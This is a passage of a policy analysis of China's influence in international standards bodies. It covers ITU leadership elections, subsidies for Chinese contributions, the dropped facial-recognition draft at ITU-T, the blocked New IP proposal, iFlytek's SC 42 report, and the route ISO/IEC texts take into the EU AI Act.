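Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was Secretary-General of the ITU from 2015 to 2022. Critics of China's influence often cite his public support for Huawei during the dispute over 5G security. 9DASHLINE reports that he accused the United States of a "loser's attitude" for opposing the company's equipment. When the head of a UN agency takes one company's side, other members have a reason to doubt his neutrality. But study groups, not the Secretary-General, approve Recommendations. China's share of Contributions rose only from 32 per cent in 2014, the year before he took office, to 36 per cent in 2018, so his arrival did not by itself bring a surge.

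In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States won the election to succeed Houlin Zhao of China as ITU secretary-general, by 139 votes to 25 for Rashid Ismailov of Russia, according to the ITU. Seizo Onoe of Japan became director of the standardisation bureau, which supports ITU-T's work. None of the five elected leaders was Chinese.

The next plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's four-yearly meeting of governments, took place in Doha in November 2026. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). Onoe kept his post, and the other three posts went to candidates from Bahrain, France and Estonia. China won seats on the ITU's 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member board that rules on disputes over radio frequencies. Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet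 governance, writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that the results leave democratic nations in control of the leadership, though the new deputy comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. She also thinks that open battles with Russia and China over internet governance are fading.

The conference also agreed to advance AI standards, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. That will mean more work for the study groups, where China has far more people than in the top offices.

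### Whether numbers amount to influence

Chinese organisations can gain from submitting a document even if nobody uses it. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to RMB 30,000 (about $4,700) to any organisation that helped write an international standard, its highest rate for any kind of standard. Exovera reports that some government bodies encourage companies to split one submission into several, which makes the totals look larger. The official forms also reward volume by recording the number of posts held, votes cast and meetings attended.

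Subsidies probably explain less of the largest companies' output. A few thousand dollars is trivial to Huawei, and Exovera points out that the payments are capped, so the most active companies may keep submitting proposals after they reach the cap. The payments are more likely to matter to universities and small firms. China had 37 academic members in ITU-T in 2022, compared with 11 for the United States.

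The complaints about weak Chinese proposals fit these incentives, but some of the people complaining compete with Chinese companies. Nobody has published a sample of proposals from several countries graded for quality. In interviews that Exovera cites, other participants said that Chinese delegates "rarely block anything" and work cleverly within the rules. Others thought being a trusted voice on a committee mattered more than submitting documents or casting votes. If so, the counts could overstate China's influence in some committees and understate it in others.

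China can lead on proposals while the United States holds more of the drafting posts, as happened in one ITU-T Question on 5G. Chinese members submitted 374 Contributions and American members 134, but both rapporteurs were American, and 31 of the 70 work items had American editors, compared with 14 that had Chinese editors. Exovera could not tell which country, if either, had prevailed.

Exovera's strongest evidence for Chinese influence is that Chinese experts often write the early documents that set the terms for later ones, such as vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures (descriptions of a system's parts and how they fit together). Chinese organisations led work on the ISO/IEC reference architecture for the internet of things, although China held no formal leadership post in the relevant groups. In ITU-T, Chinese editors led work on every standard for measuring the performance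 of smart cities. A Chinese editor was also solely responsible for ITU-T's roadmap of AI standards, which identifies gaps for future work to fill.

Even a low total can therefore include an important text, which is a good reason to take China's few projects in SC 42 seriously. Exovera's case would be stronger with evidence of use, since a roadmap can direct a decade of work or go unread. Exovera judged these documents influential mainly from their type and position. It did not compare the drafts with the final texts or trace which products and laws relied on them.

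Exovera also reviewed comments that companies and industry associations sent to NIST. The great majority thought ISO's and IEC's rules were strong enough to stop China, or any other single member, from gaining outsized influence across either organisation, but they regarded ITU-T as an exception. They told NIST to look at the quality of Chinese proposals and how widely the market adopts them. These commenters know the committees well, but many share ITI's interest in keeping governments out of them.

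The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, an American association, told NIST that Chinese companies were among the most active in attendance and voting in several working groups of 3GPP, the body that writes the technical specifications for 5G, and that a dominant presence "can certainly influence outcomes". In *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Bruer and Brake (2021) found that 3GPP's governance was generally working well. But they thought policymakers were right to be wary of Chinese attempts to manipulate it, and wanted the US government to help pay for American companies to take part.

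Chinese officeholders could achieve more than the same number of Americans if they follow one plan while the Americans answer to rival employers. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* stresses that the state agency that represents China in ISO and IEC also coordinates its standards policy at home. But a count of posts does not show whether the people who hold them follow a common plan, and the ministries' resistance to parts of China Standards 2035 suggests that Chinese participants do not always want the same thing.

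Exovera thought anxiety about China's growing membership and leadership might be "overblown", but still advised careful monitoring of individual committees on emerging technologies, including those under ISO and IEC. It also recommended giving standards bodies extra funding only if they publish who wrote each standard and how widely people use it.

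## Five episodes that test China's influence

Tracing a proposal from submission to outcome gives better evidence of influence than counting proposals. In ITU-T, the body where China is most active, opponents stopped two well-documented proposals, one on facial recognition and one on the design of the internet.

### Surveillance standards at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The newspaper relied on leaked documents, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reports that the facial recognition draft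 required a database of features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars.

According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), the draft's suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and comparing a national "fugitive library" with local population records to find people in hiding. Human rights lawyers objected that the draft made policy recommendations as well as technical ones.

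The draft never became a standard. ITU-T registered it in November 2017 as *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (ITU, 2017). In March 2020, ITU-T moved the draft to its slower approval process, which includes consulting member governments. At an April 2021 meeting, 19 European countries and the EU jointly proposed discontinuing the work, and Britain separately proposed deleting it (ITU, 2021). The study group agreed to stop the work.

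Other surveillance work went ahead. The study group's report to the ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-20)* lists 16 new or revised Recommendations on video surveillance from the same period. Most concern how the parts of a system connect or what services it should offer. One, *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), covers analysing large amounts of video and sensor data to retrieve footage, detect events and make predictions.

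The list doesn't name editors, so it is unclear how many of the 16 came from Chinese companies, but one later standard clearly did. At the meeting that dropped facial recognition, China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei proposed a standard for intelligent surveillance cameras. ITU-T published it 20 months later as *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022). It classifies and grades cameras by the kinds of analysis they can perform. Chinese companies could therefore still get a surveillance standard approved, as long as no group of governments objected to it.

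There is much less evidence that anyone uses these standards. Biometric Update reports that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. It quotes Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, who said African states "tend to go along with" what China and the ITU put forward because they cannot afford to develop their own. But the article does not name a country that had adopted a surveillance standard. Its concrete example is Uganda's purchase of Huawei cameras with facial recognition, which did not require an ITU standard.

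Even an approved standard may go unused. In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, a way of examining the contents of internet traffic, but ITIF found it unclear who uses that standard. Camera buyers can also choose standards from the IEC or from ONVIF, an industry group. One of the Financial Times's sources said proposed standards for smart street lights closely matched a ZTE product, so ZTE might still have gained if cities had required those standards in tenders.

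### New IP

New IP was a proposal to replace or extend the Internet Protocol, the system of addresses and data packets that lets separate networks exchange traffic. It concerned networks rather than AI, but it tested whether opponents could stop a proposal with strong Chinese backing. Engineers maintain the Internet Protocol through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join. In September 2019 Huawei asked ITU-T to start work on New IP, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom and a government research institute, according to Hosein Badran of the Internet Society, whom Drolet interviewed in *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*.

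Huawei presented New IP as research into the needs of future services, such as holographic calls and machinery that relies on precisely timed signals. Critics saw it as a means of control. The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* argues that the design would have put more information about users and content into each packet, making it easier to trace people.

China looked for other countries to support the idea. ITIF says China first tried to get the ITU's Asian members to present the proposal jointly and, when they didn't agree, persuaded Malaysia to lead instead. ITIF also says China used technology projects to win support in Africa. Ten African states, including Nigeria and Tanzania, submitted a paper in favour (ITU, 2020). That fits ITIF's account, but the paper alone cannot show why those governments signed it.

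In July 2020 the sponsors renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks". Chinese companies then submitted a paper on the "fundamental differences" between it and New IP, according to the ITU's list of papers (2020). Huawei's German subsidiary was among the sponsors, while the German government signed the main paper against the proposal.

Twenty-two European governments, the EU and three telecoms and internet industry organisations submitted that opposing paper, *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020). One of those organisations, RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, published it. The signatories said that nobody had shown why existing networks could not evolve to meet the new needs. They argued that managing parts of the network centrally would create single points of failure, and that addresses of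 varying length would require translation between networks. They also said that the IETF was already working on many of the same problems, and that developing countries could not afford to replace their networks.

Some opponents also had money at stake. ETNO, which represents European telecoms operators and signed the paper, warned that its members might have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. Their financial interest does not weaken the technical objections, which the sponsors had a year to answer.

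Two study groups took up the proposal in the week before Christmas 2020. In one of them, 116 delegates from 34 countries could not agree on the text, on creating the new groups the sponsors wanted, on consulting all member states or on continuing the discussion, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020). The other group reached the same result. The objectors included all 27 EU members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, as RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) reports.

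Exovera describes the outcome as a vote, but the ITU and RIPE NCC both say the groups failed to reach consensus, so opponents did not need a majority. Under consensus rules, an unopposed draft passes easily, but a determined group can block one no matter how many documents the other side submits.

Such opposition depends on someone noticing the proposal in time. ITIF says the US government acted late, after companies had alerted it. New IP was also unusually easy to rally opposition against, because it threatened the basic design of the internet. A proposal to grade surveillance cameras or define terms for smart cities is unlikely to unite 22 governments against it.

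The DNS Research Federation argues that New IP's supporters broke it into smaller parts and submitted them to several bodies under other names, most recently in July 2022. Badran gives two examples from that year, a proposal on "intrinsic security" at an ITU assembly in March and one on "IPv6+" at a development conference in June. Some of these proposals probably descend from New IP. But the Federation accepts that they address real engineering problems, and it identifies them by features broad enough to fit other network research.

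### iFlytek and the Entity List

In May 2019 ISO and IEC approved a project led by iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, to write a report on computational approaches to AI. That October the US government put iFlytek on its Entity List over its role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Exports of American technology to foreign organisations on the list need a licence. Work on the report continued in SC 42, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2021. According to Exovera, it was reportedly the first ISO and IEC technical report on AI to be led by China.

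The listing did not remove iFlytek from the committee, because the United States does not control ISO's membership. It mainly created a problem for the committee's American experts. US export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer who explained unpublished details to someone from a listed company might be exporting without a licence.

Huawei's listing in May 2019 had already raised this problem in many standards bodies. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) reports that American companies withdrew from some of them because they feared breaking the law, and that companies outside US jurisdiction took their place. Some bodies moved to Europe or elsewhere, and Chinese companies set up parallel groups at home, many of them closed to foreigners. A company that stays away from a body gives up the chance to write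 the first draft of a standard there, but ITIF does not name the American companies or say that any of them left SC 42.

The Commerce Department responded in June 2020 by letting American companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence when developing standards. This exemption did not cover iFlytek, whose report was already out when the department extended the exemption to all organisations on the Entity List in September 2022. ITIF was still asking for a clearer and broader exemption in January 2023. The department revised the rule in July 2024 so that export controls would not discourage legitimate standards work.

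The report gave iFlytek little power because, like other technical reports, it sets no requirements. ISO (2021) describes it as an overview of the state of the art that covers the main characteristics and algorithms of AI systems. iFlytek gained experience and prestige from leading it, and perhaps some influence over how later documents describe the field. US policy caused the more serious consequence, which was the withdrawal of American companies.

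### The EU AI Act

European law gives ISO/IEC texts on AI a clear route to legal weight. The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has cited for this purpose, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act.

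A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, is responsible for these standards. It can adopt an ISO/IEC text as it stands, change it or write its own. It has already adopted ISO/IEC 22989. An adopted standard brings the presumption of compliance only if the Commission also cites it.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have some of the procedures it needs for the EU AI Act, but cannot rely on the certificate to show that it complies. The standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with objectives that the organisation largely sets for itself, while the Act is concerned with particular products and with the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people they affect. The European committee therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, which went out for public comment in October 2025.

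The European standards are behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU has also limited who can decide on such standards. Under a law of December 2022, only national standards bodies may take the main decisions, including adoption, on standards the Commission has requested. This made the most difference at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where companies from outside Europe had been able to vote directly, because national bodies already did the voting in CEN and CENELEC. The limits apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones, although ChinaFile's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* (2022) presents the Commission's standards strategy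 of February 2022 as part of an effort to push back against China. Experts from a Chinese company's European subsidiary can still help draft the standards.

If Chinese experts got a favourable clause into an SC 42 standard, it would have to get through a European committee, a vote of European national bodies and a Commission decision before it had this effect in EU law. The Commission's decision not to rely on 42001 suggests that these checks work, although the obstacle was the standard's purpose, not its origin.

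Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, argued in 2025 that Europe still needs a stronger, better coordinated effort on standards. It wants European countries to agree on positions well before a vote, send more experts, link standards to research funding, and work with partners such as Japan, South Korea and India. Its main examples are telecoms and chips for electric cars.

Clingendael's figures support the case for coordination better than the case for more posts. In March 2025 Germany held 134 ISO committee secretariats, China 90 and France 82. (Clingendael ranks China second, but its own table gives the United States 92.) Clingendael says European countries are slow to agree and often vote differently from one another, while China can sometimes persuade others to vote with it.

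Practitioners told Clingendael that countries align their votes even though the rules forbid it. Europe would have to be careful not to do the same, because an EU voting bloc would give other members a reason to form their own. Sharing analysis and agreeing on priorities early would help European experts write better drafts.

### Standards along the Digital Silk Road

China can also spread its standards outside the Geneva standards bodies, for example through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road programme of investment and cooperation abroad. According to Clingendael, China had signed 90 agreements on standards cooperation with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. That total covers all industries, and Clingendael gives no separate figure for AI or the Digital Silk Road.

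The agreements followed government action plans of 2015 and 2018 that promoted mutual recognition of standards in manufacturing and the use of Chinese telecoms standards in partner countries. China also began translating its standards into other languages. The number of agreements is a poor guide to what partners must do. "Cooperation" could mean anything from exchanging documents to accepting products that meet a Chinese standard, and only the latter would change what a foreign supplier has to build.

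Clingendael expects the agreements to give China more votes in international bodies, because countries that have adopted Chinese standards will have reason to support them there. The New IP dispute is some evidence for this, since ten African states backed the proposal. But ITU-T did not adopt it, and the states may have backed it for reasons unrelated to any agreement on standards.

The evidence of equipment sales is stronger. Exovera cites a 2020 study for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that found 398 reported exports of Chinese smart city technology to 106 countries, including US allies. A city that buys such a system also gets its data formats and interfaces, and any cameras or software it later buys from another company have to work with them. The Chinese design becomes the local standard in practice, although no committee has approved it and no law requires it.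 How far this happens depends on the contract, and the 398 reported exports do not show how many cities found it hard to change supplier.

Exovera argues that sales and committee work reinforce each other. Chinese experts can point to projects abroad as proof that a proposal meets a real need, and the resulting international standard makes later sales easier. Smart cities are its best example, because China has a large export business in them and holds all the leadership posts in the relevant ISO/IEC working group. To confirm that the standards help sales, researchers would need to find foreign tenders or regulations that cite the group's standards.

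Exovera expects China to make steadier gains through sales than through the committees. That is plausible, since Chinese suppliers already have a strong position in many developing countries.
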